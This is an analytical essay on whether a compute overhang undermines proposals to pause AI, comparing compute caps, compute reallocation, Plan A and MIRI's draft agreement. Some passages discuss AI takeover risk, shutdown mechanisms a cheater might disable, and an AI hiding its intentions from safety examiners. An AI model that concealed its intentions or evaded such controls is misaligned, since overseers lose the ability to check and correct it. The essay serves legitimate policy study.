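In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. No leading laboratory stopped.

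The halt would have covered only the largest training runs, so companies could have kept buying chips, selling services and improving their methods on smaller models. At the recent growth rate, the stock of chips would have grown by about 60% during the halt, and perhaps somewhat more, since chip sales were rising faster in 2023. But the resulting jump in compute would still have been far smaller than the usual increase from one model generation to the next.

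The halt would also have restricted companies unequally. OpenAI already had GPT-4, while most competitors could have spent the six months training models up to that level. Laboratories could also have prepared their next large training runs during the halt, so the delay might have been shorter than six months.

The overhang is therefore a fairly weak objection to the 2023 proposal. A better one is that six months was little time to write protocols and get competing companies to adopt them, and the signatories set no test for whether the protocols were good enough. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* distances the campaign group's proposal from the letter for this reason. PauseAI wants a pause with no fixed length, ending only when people broadly agree that they know how to build aligned AI.

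### A cap on training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, contains a draft treaty whose main provision would ban the development of AI systems that use more than a set amount of computation. The drafters borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They would prohibit the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build and deploy them safely.

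A ban above a threshold does not, on its own, restrict anything below that threshold, including research on better methods, or limit chip production. The overhang argument therefore applies more strongly to this proposal than to the others. If chip purchases keep growing at the recent rate, the compute available could jump 2.5-fold after one year, 16-fold after three and nearly 100-fold after five, before counting better methods. Because the cap ends when experts are confident, nobody knows in advance how large the jump will be.

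A commenter on the AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that the first models trained after a cap could be more capable than the ones it prevented. While compute grows quickly, developers focus on getting some benefit from the newest chips and neglect ways to save compute that are harder to find. A cap would give them a reason to look for these, and later models would benefit if some of the resulting methods also work in very large runs. The commenter concedes that most may not, and the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a few scale-dependent methods account for most past gains supports that doubt.

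Researchers can still do safety work on existing models under the cap. The cap is also easy to lift gradually, since the treaty's members only need to agree on a higher threshold. How long it delays a dangerous model depends mostly on how soon better methods make one possible below the threshold.

PauseAI tries to close that gap with extra conditions. It would pause any large general model that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 operations in training, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The capability condition catches small models that better methods have made powerful, though PauseAI admits that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Ordinary models passed GPT-4 long ago, so in 2026 this rule would stop almost all work on new general models, including models less capable than those already on sale.

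### Moving chips away from capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capability research from January 2027. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the share of compute used for each. An independent auditor would check the published figures.

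In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts by spending 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on customers and 4% on research that adds little to capabilities. They illustrate a reallocation that cuts capability research to 19% and raises the share for customers to 51% and for the other research to 11%. They count as capability work anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, as well as customer traffic that the company later uses for training. This broad definition makes it harder to disguise capability research as something else. It also means that safety researchers who need to train strong models must compete for compute within the 15%.

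Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Under the equations in Gan's model, that is a reasonable estimate if the explosion was two years away. Reducing the share of compute used for research from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. Research speed in the model depends on the square root of compute, so research slows to a little under half its former speed. The explosion would then arrive about 10 months late if the company's compute doubles every six months, and about 13 months late if it grows 2.5-fold a year. If the explosion was one year away, the delay would be 7 to 9 months.

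Any rule that holds capability research to a constant share of compute would gain most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project calls this a weakness because it would rather slow down later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, and their colleagues also favor a later start. They want governments to define in advance when automated AI research becomes severely risky, and to encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only after that point. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks at all.

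The company would keep all its chips and could move them back from customers and safety research to capability research, so the plan creates an overhang by design. But this overhang would grow differently from one created by a fixed limit. Suppose a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. One version of the rule freezes capability research at the amount of compute it uses today, and the other limits it to 15% of the company's total. The table shows how far research compute would rise above its previous peak if the company returned to a 64% share.

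| Time under the rule | Jump after a fixed limit | Jump after a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 4.3 times |
| 5 years | 98 times | 4.3 times |

Under the percentage cap, research compute grows with the company's total compute. After about 19 months, 15% of the company's chips provide as much computation as 64% did at the start. From then on, the possible jump stays at 4.3 times, so extending the cap does not add to the overhang. The downside of an extension for everyone else then comes mainly from rivals who are not slowing down.

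A 4.3-fold jump is still large, and the plan's published shares offer limited protection against it. An auditor would notice if a company returned to its old split of chips, but the logs couldn't prevent the change. In Larsen and Dean's example, returning to the old split would take almost a third of the company's chips away from customers and cost it a great deal of revenue. The company might accept that loss if it expected to win most of the market with its next model. It could reassign chips from safety research without losing any revenue.

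Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or MIRI's international agreement. If neither is ready by early 2028, the companies must either extend the cap or return to full speed with about two and a half times their previous research compute. A company under competitive pressure would find it hard to extend the cap alone. Whether the cap ends safely therefore depends on governments setting up one of the two, so the proposal is best judged as the first part of a longer plan.

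Companies could save up more than chips. The AI Futures Project considers a stricter rule under which all of a company's compute serves outside customers. It sees two main pitfalls. Companies might generate training data beforehand and save it for later, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Companies might also have an outside firm generate data and send it back. The group therefore suggests that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data while the rule applies.

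Chinese developers might not join a cap on compute. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It expects limits on American companies' compute to erase much of the lead, but probably not all of it. The United States could therefore stay ahead through a one-year cap, but would be much less likely to do so if the cap were extended several times.

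The same chips would be more worrying under a longer agreement. The AI Futures Project itself warns that international agreements can leave a lot of compute unused for capability research, which "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". It considers the problem less important for domestic rules, which it expects to last only a limited time.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends a longer agreement, Plan A, which it sets out in the scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips, training takes place only in audited data centres, and developers publish their research.

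The deal starts restricting progress around 2030, long before 2035. It holds back better software while the stock of chips keeps growing, so capabilities rise mainly through bigger training runs. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates from the plan's figures that the world would have about 100 times as much AI compute by 2033, and another 100 times as much by 2040. It compares these chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city with a fire at the gates.

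The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Gan's square-root rule makes it about 3.2 times as fast. The table applies both estimates to an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Length by the AI Futures Project's estimate | Length by Gan's rule |
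|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 2 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | About 4 days |

The shortest figures come from extending both rules far beyond any evidence. AI systems could finish an intelligence explosion in a day only if they could improve themselves without large training runs. But even five weeks would leave governments little time to react.

Forbidden algorithms would also accumulate under the agreement. Developers may study new algorithms but have to publish them, and the body that runs the agreement decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden ones at once. Over time, more companies and countries would own enough chips for an intelligence explosion of their own, so more of them could break the agreement.

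The plan's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would work only while China kept sending encrypted permission messages. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on American messages in the same way. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and stop sending the messages. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this kind of reversibility as one of the plan's four principles, along with buying time, publishing research and spreading AI widely.

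Forethought doubts that this threat would work. If inspectors took several days to detect a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its models and methods to safety before the attack. After detection, the other country would have to act at once, but the cheater might have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its buildings.

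Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would strike in return. The same logic would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would then lose its own, but Plan A needs China to be willing to do so. China would also end up weaker relative to America. Both countries would keep their older chips in storage beyond the other's reach, and China's stock is far smaller, so its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

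Besides data centres, the attack would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought considers having reliable AI systems carry out the attack automatically. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry without anyone deciding to attack.

Whether the danger from accumulated chips outweighs the benefit of ten years of delay depends on the risk people would face without Plan A. For someone who expects a 75% chance of catastrophe without Plan A, 20% if it holds and 95% if it breaks down, the plan lowers the risk unless the chance of a breakdown exceeds about 73%. Someone who expects 10% without the plan, 5% if it holds and 50% if it breaks down should reject it if the chance of a breakdown exceeds about 11%. They might hold this view because they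 think ordinary progress would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. These probabilities are invented, but Forethought also argues that a faster intelligence explosion adds little risk in the eyes of someone who is already very pessimistic.

Plan A is good for safety work. Its pause, from 2035 to 2040, comes at roughly the stage Bostrom favours, when researchers can study and use AI as capable as the best human experts. They could also use the extra chips and read everyone else's published methods. The pause might not end in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would let it continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. In Gan's example, growing compute makes voluntary cooperation fail within about two years unless monitoring is cheap, which suggests that even five years is ambitious.

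### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement, which Larsen and Dean call Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, stop dangerous AI research and restrict chips. People could keep using safe, existing AI applications. The restrictions would last until AI development could proceed without the risks that prompted them.

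Restricting research as well as training lets fewer unused methods build up than capping training compute alone. How many chips build up depends on how they are restricted. If the coalition only tracks chips and keeps them in monitored data centres, secret training becomes harder, but companies can keep buying chips to serve customers. Ten years of growth at the recent rate would then multiply the stock by more than 9,000. If the coalition also limits chip production, the stock grows little or not at all. A limit on production would therefore reduce the danger of a breakdown more than almost any other addition to the agreement.

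The agreement sets no date for everyone to resume development, so a jump in capabilities would occur mainly if the agreement collapsed or its members decided too early that development had become safe. Countries outside the coalition, and members with hidden chips, could keep working towards superintelligence. If the coalition holds, it could provide more time than any other proposal discussed here.

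Researchers would spend that time with fairly weak models, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the best safety work needs advanced ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts instead from the belief that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who accepts this loses little by forgoing experience with stronger versions of those methods, but anyone who doesn't has reason to prefer rules that allow some progress.

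### Remedies and what they cost

Limiting chip production addresses the cause of the overhang. PauseAI supports pausing relevant hardware improvements along with large models. Forethought suggests reversing Plan A's order, so that governments first ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments will find it very hard to destroy chips they have already built. If they start with a ban, they can add chips later, although switching would be slow.

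The drawback is that better software may be a more dangerous route to the same capability than bigger models. A very large model can reason in written text that people can check, while a smaller and more efficient one might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. New software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. A hardware freeze would leave customers and safety researchers with fewer chips. Forethought isn't sure which order is safer overall, but leans towards freezing hardware first.

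Staged lifting leaves the chips in place and controls how quickly developers may use them. A company going from a 15% research share back to 64% in twelve equal proportional monthly steps would raise its share by about 13% each month, so outsiders could examine the results along the way. Larsen and Dean's audited disclosures would provide the measurements. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests combining a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax below it, and a government could lower such a tax gradually. Staged lifting is politically difficult because regulators would need firm control over companies for months after the original restriction had ended, while rivals outside the rules moved ahead. A tax also lets a company pay to go faster when it expects a large enough reward.

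Tying the end of a restriction to safety evidence keeps it from ending on an arbitrary date, but doesn't shrink the overhang. PauseAI quotes Belrose's estimate that chips would give at least 16 times as much performance for the same price after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If the safety condition were met in year ten, lifting the restriction would therefore allow a large jump in compute unless another remedy accompanied it. How long the restriction lasts also depends on which condition is chosen. PauseAI mentions both a "good enough consensus" that people know how to align AI and the ability to build provably safe AI. Requiring provable safety could make the restriction permanent, because a proof might never be found, whereas a consensus could form within years.

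A standing regime has no end date, so it avoids the sudden ending. The AI Futures Project treats a complete halt as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training. Its preferred rule has outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's planned work, and forbids work above a limit such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company could speed up when it had good evidence of safety and would have to slow down when it didn't. PauseAI would also allow individual training runs that developers could show to be safe.

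Because this flexible approach relies on assessors' judgement, companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use doubtful estimates to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers compute limits harder to abuse in this way because they apply equally to every frontier company. Audits would also have to be in place before anyone could rely on them, and here the project's plan overlaps with Leicht's preference for starting with transparency and audits.

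### A pause that never ends

A pause without an end date removes premise 2 of the overhang argument but is open to a different objection. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett cited earlier on compute caps) argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one and probably harmful overall. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end.

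Barnett distinguishes moratoriums that governments soon lift, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, from those that become lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expects an AI pause to become a lasting ban too if developers must prove that a system is safe, because an AI could hide its intentions even from careful examiners. He thinks developers might fail such a test for decades.

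He thinks the overhang could itself make a pause permanent. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the jump would be when it ends, and governments that foresee the jump may keep postponing the end or lift the rules only very slowly. Lifting them very slowly would solve the overhang problem, however, so one of the outcomes he worries about is also a remedy.

He mainly objects to the enforcement a long pause would need. As chips and algorithms improve, more people could afford to train a dangerous model, and any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. He compares such countries to tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to close them. He thinks enforcing the ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the damage to institutions could outlast the pause. People would also lose the cures and wealth that advanced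 AI might bring.

His argument is weakest against short restrictions that turn into lasting regulation, and strongest against a complete ban that only a proof of safety can end. Limits on chip production would weaken it somewhat by keeping dangerous training expensive for longer, but better algorithms would still lower the cost. Some of his examples are mixed evidence. He counts the 1958 halt to nuclear tests as a pause that became law, but it collapsed in 1961 with a burst of Soviet tests, and the 1963 treaty still allowed testing underground.

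### The five proposals compared

The figures for chips assume growth of 2.5-fold a year, except for Plan A, which has its own schedule.

| Proposal | Capacity accumulated | Manner of ending | Time gained | Overhang outweighs the gain if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt (2023) | About 60% more chips | After six months unless extended | Up to 6 months | Laboratories restart together having learned almost nothing |
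| Training-compute cap alone | 16 times the chips after 3 years, plus better methods | When experts are confident; sudden unless the threshold rises in steps | Until better methods defeat the threshold | The cap lasts for years, chip purchases continue and it ends all at once |
| Compute reallocation | A possible return to 2.5 times the old research compute after 1 year; the jump never exceeds 4.3 times | A successor agreement, or a return to old habits | About 1 year | No successor is ready and the year produced little safety work |
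| Plan A | About 100 times the chips by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040, plus forbidden methods | Planned restart in 2040, or breakdown | About 10 years | The deal is likely to break down with the chips intact, and the risk without it was low |
| MIRI's agreement | Little if it limits chip production; thousands of times the chips in 10 years if it only tracks them | When development can proceed safely, or collapse | As long as the coalition holds | Chips keep accumulating and the coalition collapses before researchers know how to build safe AI |

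## Who has to prove what

Each of those five proposals has terms that people can put into a calculation. Most arguments about pausing AI include no such terms, and many people treat the compute overhang as decisive.

### Why the argument seems decisive

On LessWrong, a user called yams asked people to stop appealing to compute overhang, writing that AI progress had accelerated chip manufacture so much that an already weak argument had become almost indefensible. The person who wrote *Against “argument from overhang risk”* agreed, and pointed to companies' attempts to build or restart nuclear power plants near data centres. This answers premise 1 with the demand reply that a pause would reduce investment in hardware.

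To explain why the argument persuades people anyway, yams described a typical exchange. A supporter of pausing asks developers to stop until safety catches up, but gives no dates, thresholds or conditions for resuming. An opponent replies with numbers and a mechanism, and the supporter has nothing equally precise. yams thought the overhang should be a minor point in a pause proposal, a reminder to check the figures and remove any terms that would allow a dangerous jump. But yams also said that some versions of a pause would make everyone else less safe, and criticised supporters for often preferring not to look into this.

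The 32,000-fold estimate discussed earlier shows how a debate can come to center on one number. The commenter who calculated it told readers they only had to agree that large, sudden changes are risky and that a factor of 32,000 is such a change, even if they doubted that the best safety work requires advanced models. The post's author replied by asking what would happen if the pause lasted ten years. By the commenter's method, the factor would be 2^50, or about a million billion, and a training run that cost $1 billion before the pause would cost about $1 trillion after it. The multiplication is correct, but the growth rates can't continue for ten years.

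Chips are also easier to count than the benefits of a pause, because researchers can look up chip sales but have no agreed unit for progress in safety research or trust between governments. A quick calculation tends to include the overhang and leave out what people achieved during the pause. If nobody states the terms of the pause, an opponent can imagine a long cap on training compute that ends suddenly, while a supporter can imagine a treaty that also limits chips.

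Other explanations concern motives. yams suspected some people of using the overhang to make support for faster AI development sound like concern for safety. The argument lets people who fear AI keep building it, because continuing becomes the cautious choice. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* presents Sam Altman's use of the argument in 2023 as an example of executives adopting any argument that might excuse racing. yams also mentioned a less suspicious explanation, that many people accepted the argument years ago and are hard to talk out of it.

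These motives don't show that the argument is wrong, because its premises are true or false no matter who states them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They think most such arguments fail on their merits, and advise only against giving an argument extra weight because an executive made it. If an executive would make the argument whether or not it was true, their making it isn't evidence either way. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for a claim, such as a company's private estimate of how quickly it could resume a large training run.

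### Two burdens of proof

Nora Belrose argued that governments don't pause most new technologies, so people who want a moratorium on AI must show that the moratorium's benefits would significantly outweigh its drawbacks. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* puts a burden on opponents of a pause, because it presumes that a second-order effect is smaller than the first-order one until someone shows otherwise.

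Belrose's claim is about the whole decision to impose a moratorium, while the post's presumption is about one item in the calculation, so both burdens apply and meeting one doesn't meet the other. Suppose a halt to large training runs would lower the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points if developers resumed at their old pace, but catch-up growth would cancel one of those points. An opponent who said the overhang made the halt dangerous would be wrong, but a supporter would still have to show that a two-point reduction was worth the delayed medicines, lost income and cost of enforcement.

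If supporters can't show that a pause would help, then under Belrose's rule governments shouldn't impose one. It doesn't follow that a pause would increase the danger. Belrose also thinks an imperfect pause probably would, by adding more risk through the overhang than it removed through extra research. By the post's standard, she has to support that claim too. She estimates how much hardware would improve, but not how much risk the improvement would add or how much the research would remove.

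Belrose's starting point also depends on what people compare AI with. Governments let companies sell most new software without permission, but American drug makers have had to show since 1938 that a new drug is safe before selling it. If people compared AI to an asteroid that might hit the Earth, they would want to act unless someone showed that it would miss. The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because drug makers can run trials, whereas there is no accepted test for whether an advanced AI is safe. Requiring developers to prove safety could therefore amount to a ban.

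For this reason, some people in the debate would rather drop the phrase "burden of proof" and have everyone give a starting estimate and their reasons for it. They object that the phrase hides the choice of comparison and implies that one side has no work to do. One of them gives the example of placing the burden on supporters of vaccines because putting something into one's body is unusual. A defender of the phrase replied that anyone who wants to convince others of a claim must justify it. On that view, supporters of a pause and opponents who warn of an overhang both have a burden.

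### How often indirect effects outweigh direct ones

The presumption against second-order effects is partly a claim about how policies usually turn out, so evidence from other fields can test it. Economists have studied one such effect in detail. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, so the better engine saves less fuel than expected. Stern (2020) defines this rebound effect as

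R = 1 − actual savings / potential savings

If a better engine could save 100 litres of fuel and the owner's extra driving uses up 30 of them, the rebound is 30%. When the rebound is above 100%, people use more energy than before. Economists call this backfire, or Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that greater efficiency would increase energy use.

The same formula can describe a pause. Potential savings are the reduction in risk if developers resumed at their old pace, and actual savings are the reduction that remains after they catch up. A value between 0 and 100% means that a pause helps less than it seems (the weak conclusion), and a value above 100% means that it does harm (the strong conclusion).

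Most estimates of the rebound effect for energy fall between 0 and 100%. *The rebound effect in road transport*, a review of 76 studies, found an average of 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run, counting only extra driving and similar direct responses. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) also counted what households do with the money they save, and found an average of 41% to 52% across 43 studies.

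Estimates for whole economies are higher, because they include effects on prices, wages and growth. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies that simulated economies with and without an improvement in efficiency, and found an average rebound of 58%. Another 12 studies using other methods averaged 71%, according to UMass Amherst. Most of these estimates come from models, and they vary enormously. *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, Part I* (Heun et al., 2025) points out that economists still disagree about whether rebound is usually above or below 50%.

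Some estimates show backfire. In the review by Brockway and colleagues, a 5% improvement in efficiency across Scottish industry leads to a rebound of more than 130%, while the same improvement across the United Kingdom leads to about 30%. The results differ mainly because Scotland can sell a lot of electricity to England and Wales, whereas the United Kingdom as a whole exports little. One estimate for China is 208%. In some calculations based on household spending, backfire appears in more than half of the countries examined.

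The energy literature therefore supports a limited version of the presumption. Indirect effects usually don't reverse the direct effect, but they often cancel about half of it, so it isn't safe to assume they are small. At the productivity Gan estimates for safety research, catch-up cancelled between a third and just over half of the benefit of a one-year pause. The similarity is a coincidence, since his numbers come from his assumptions about AI.

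### When indirect effects do win

The 2010 change to OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, is a clearer case of reversal. Its maker replaced the pills with a version that was harder to abuse. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), Evans, Lieber and Power found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after opioid consumption stopped rising. Each opioid death the new pill prevented was matched by an extra heroin death, a rebound of about 100%.

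Over a longer period, the result was worse. Powell and Pacula (2021) concluded in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* that the reformulation raised the overall overdose rate. Fatal overdoses involving fentanyl and cocaine later rose more in states where more people had misused OxyContin. The illegal markets that former OxyContin users turned to had grown and begun selling other drugs, so the indirect harm kept increasing long after those users switched.

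Firefighting looks more like an AI pause, because putting out a fire leaves fuel for the next one. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) simulated thousands of wildfires that differed only in how hard people fought them. With the most aggressive firefighting, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled. The total area burned was still smaller than with no firefighting, but it grew by 3.7% a year instead of 0.7% as fuel accumulated. Whether firefighting helps may therefore depend on whether we care more about total area burned or severe fires. People can disagree about the overhang for a similar reason, if some count the months before dangerous AI arrives and others count the months with advanced models.

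Much of the increase in severity in this simulation occurs because crews put out mild fires easily, leaving mostly severe ones, rather than because fuel accumulates. A pause could have a similar effect if only careful developers obeyed it. Belrose predicts this for a pause that covers only some countries, and it could happen even if no spare chips accumulated.

These cases suggest when reversal is likely. Evans and colleagues blame readily available substitutes, and easy substitution also raises rebound in the energy models. Scotland's exports show that the indirect effect can be much larger when the response isn't limited to local demand. In the OxyContin case, the response also created a lasting illegal market that kept growing by itself.

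If one country caps training compute, foreign developers can carry on and domestic ones can look for better algorithms. A worldwide agreement that limits chips and research leaves fewer substitutes. This comparison helps show which pauses need the closest examination, but it doesn't give a probability that a pause would backfire, because the examples aren't a random sample of policies and none of them involves AI.

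### A pause brought on by mass unemployment

In the exchange that yams began, another commenter, who isn't generally a fan of the overhang argument, described a situation in which the overhang might matter. The commenter expects governments to pause AI only after enormous numbers of people have lost their jobs to it. By then, AI would be close to doing all AI research without people. If the pause didn't restrict research on algorithms, even a small saving in computation could let developers build a dangerous model despite the pause.

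yams replied that four things would have to be true for this to count against pausing in general:

1. Governments are by far most likely to pause AI only in response to unemployment.
2. An AI that causes that much unemployment is very close to automating AI research.
3. The time between the start of the pause and major advances in algorithms is long enough for the stock of chips to grow.
4. That time is too short for safety research to achieve much before the new algorithms defeat the pause.

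yams thought it unlikely that all four would hold, and added that the terms of the pause would affect the chances. The commenter considered the first two quite likely but was much less confident about the others.

They disagreed about the first condition because yams thought other events could also make a pause popular, such as a frightening accident or an influential film. The commenter doubted that films change much, and thought only a narrow range of accidents would frighten people enough. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security incidents rather than job losses, which supports yams's view, but the commenter was talking about governments, not companies.

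On the second condition, yams thought that existing technology could already automate more than 30% of work in developed countries if the costs were right, so mass unemployment could come well before AI could take over AI research. The commenter put the share at 1% or less, because models such as GPT-4 were too unreliable. They argued that making models reliable enough would also make them better at research, and that most people might not notice the improvement until it was too late. Models have advanced a great deal since GPT-4, and OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for each day its researchers work. This suggests that AI can take over much of AI research without mass unemployment coming first, which supports the commenter's worry.

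### Multiplying the four conditions

The chance that all four conditions hold is

P(1) × P(2 if 1 holds) × P(3 if 1 and 2 hold) × P(4 if 1, 2 and 3 hold)

Suppose these probabilities are 70%, 70%, 40% and 40%. Their product is about 8%, so someone can think two of the conditions are likely and the other two plausible, and still consider the whole scenario improbable.

The calculation is wrong if people estimate each condition's probability separately and ignore the links between conditions. The first two may have a common cause. If the public can't see how fast AI is improving, they may ignore it until it takes their jobs, and by then AI may be nearly able to automate research. If the first condition raises the chance of the second from 70% to 90%, the product rises to about 10%. In the extreme case of four conditions that each have a 50% chance but always occur together, the probability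 of all four is 50%, while multiplying the separate estimates gives 6%.

The third condition makes the fourth less likely, because both depend on how long the pause lasts before better algorithms defeat it. Suppose this is equally likely to happen at any moment in the first five years. If the stock of chips needs at least three years to grow significantly, the third condition has a 40% chance of holding. If safety research needs two years to achieve much, the fourth also has a 40% chance. Multiplying these gives 16%, but the chance that both hold is zero, because the pause can't last both more than three years and less than two. If chips need only one year and safety research needs three, the separate chances are 80% and 60%. Their product is 48%, but the chance that both hold is 40%.

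The list of conditions also depends on the question. If a government is already considering a pause because of unemployment, the first condition is met, and the product in the original example rises from 8% to 11%. A full estimate would also add the chance that a pause with another cause could produce a dangerous overhang. The benefits of a pause depend on several conditions too, such as governments agreeing on terms, inspectors catching violations and researchers using the time well. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for harm should do the same with these.

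Even if all four conditions held, the pause might have been useless rather than harmful. yams asked how things would go better without a pause, since an AI on the verge of automating research would presumably reach that point sooner. To establish that the pause did harm, the commenter would also have to show that the danger the extra chips added to the final stage outweighed the benefit of the delay.

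### What each side owes

Someone who proposes a pause should give terms that answer the five questions used to test the proposals above, and estimate how much good the pause would do. "Until it is safe" isn't enough, because it leaves open what may keep growing and who decides when to resume. An example specific enough to examine is a worldwide two-year cap on training compute that doesn't limit chip purchases and rises to its final level in four equal proportional steps. At the recent growth rate, the stock of chips would grow about sixfold during the cap, and each step would allow training runs about 1.6 times as large as before.

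An opponent who says that the overhang would make this pause harmful has to show more than the sixfold growth in chips. They also have to say how soon developers could use the chips, what would go wrong as a result, and how much risk that would add. For example, developers might test each model for less time, or researchers might lose months of work with intermediate models. Suppose the supporter has good grounds for saying that the cap would lower the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points before any catch-up. The opponent then has to show that catch-up would add more than three. If it added only one and a half, the rebound would be 50%, and the pause would still make people safer.

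Neither side can give exact figures, but each can give a range and state its assumptions, so that others can test how changing them affects the result. An opponent of the pause who can't estimate the harm can still ask the supporter to add a term to the pause that would prevent it, such as a limit on chip production. The supporter then has to say whether the pause would still be feasible with that term, and what the downsides would be.
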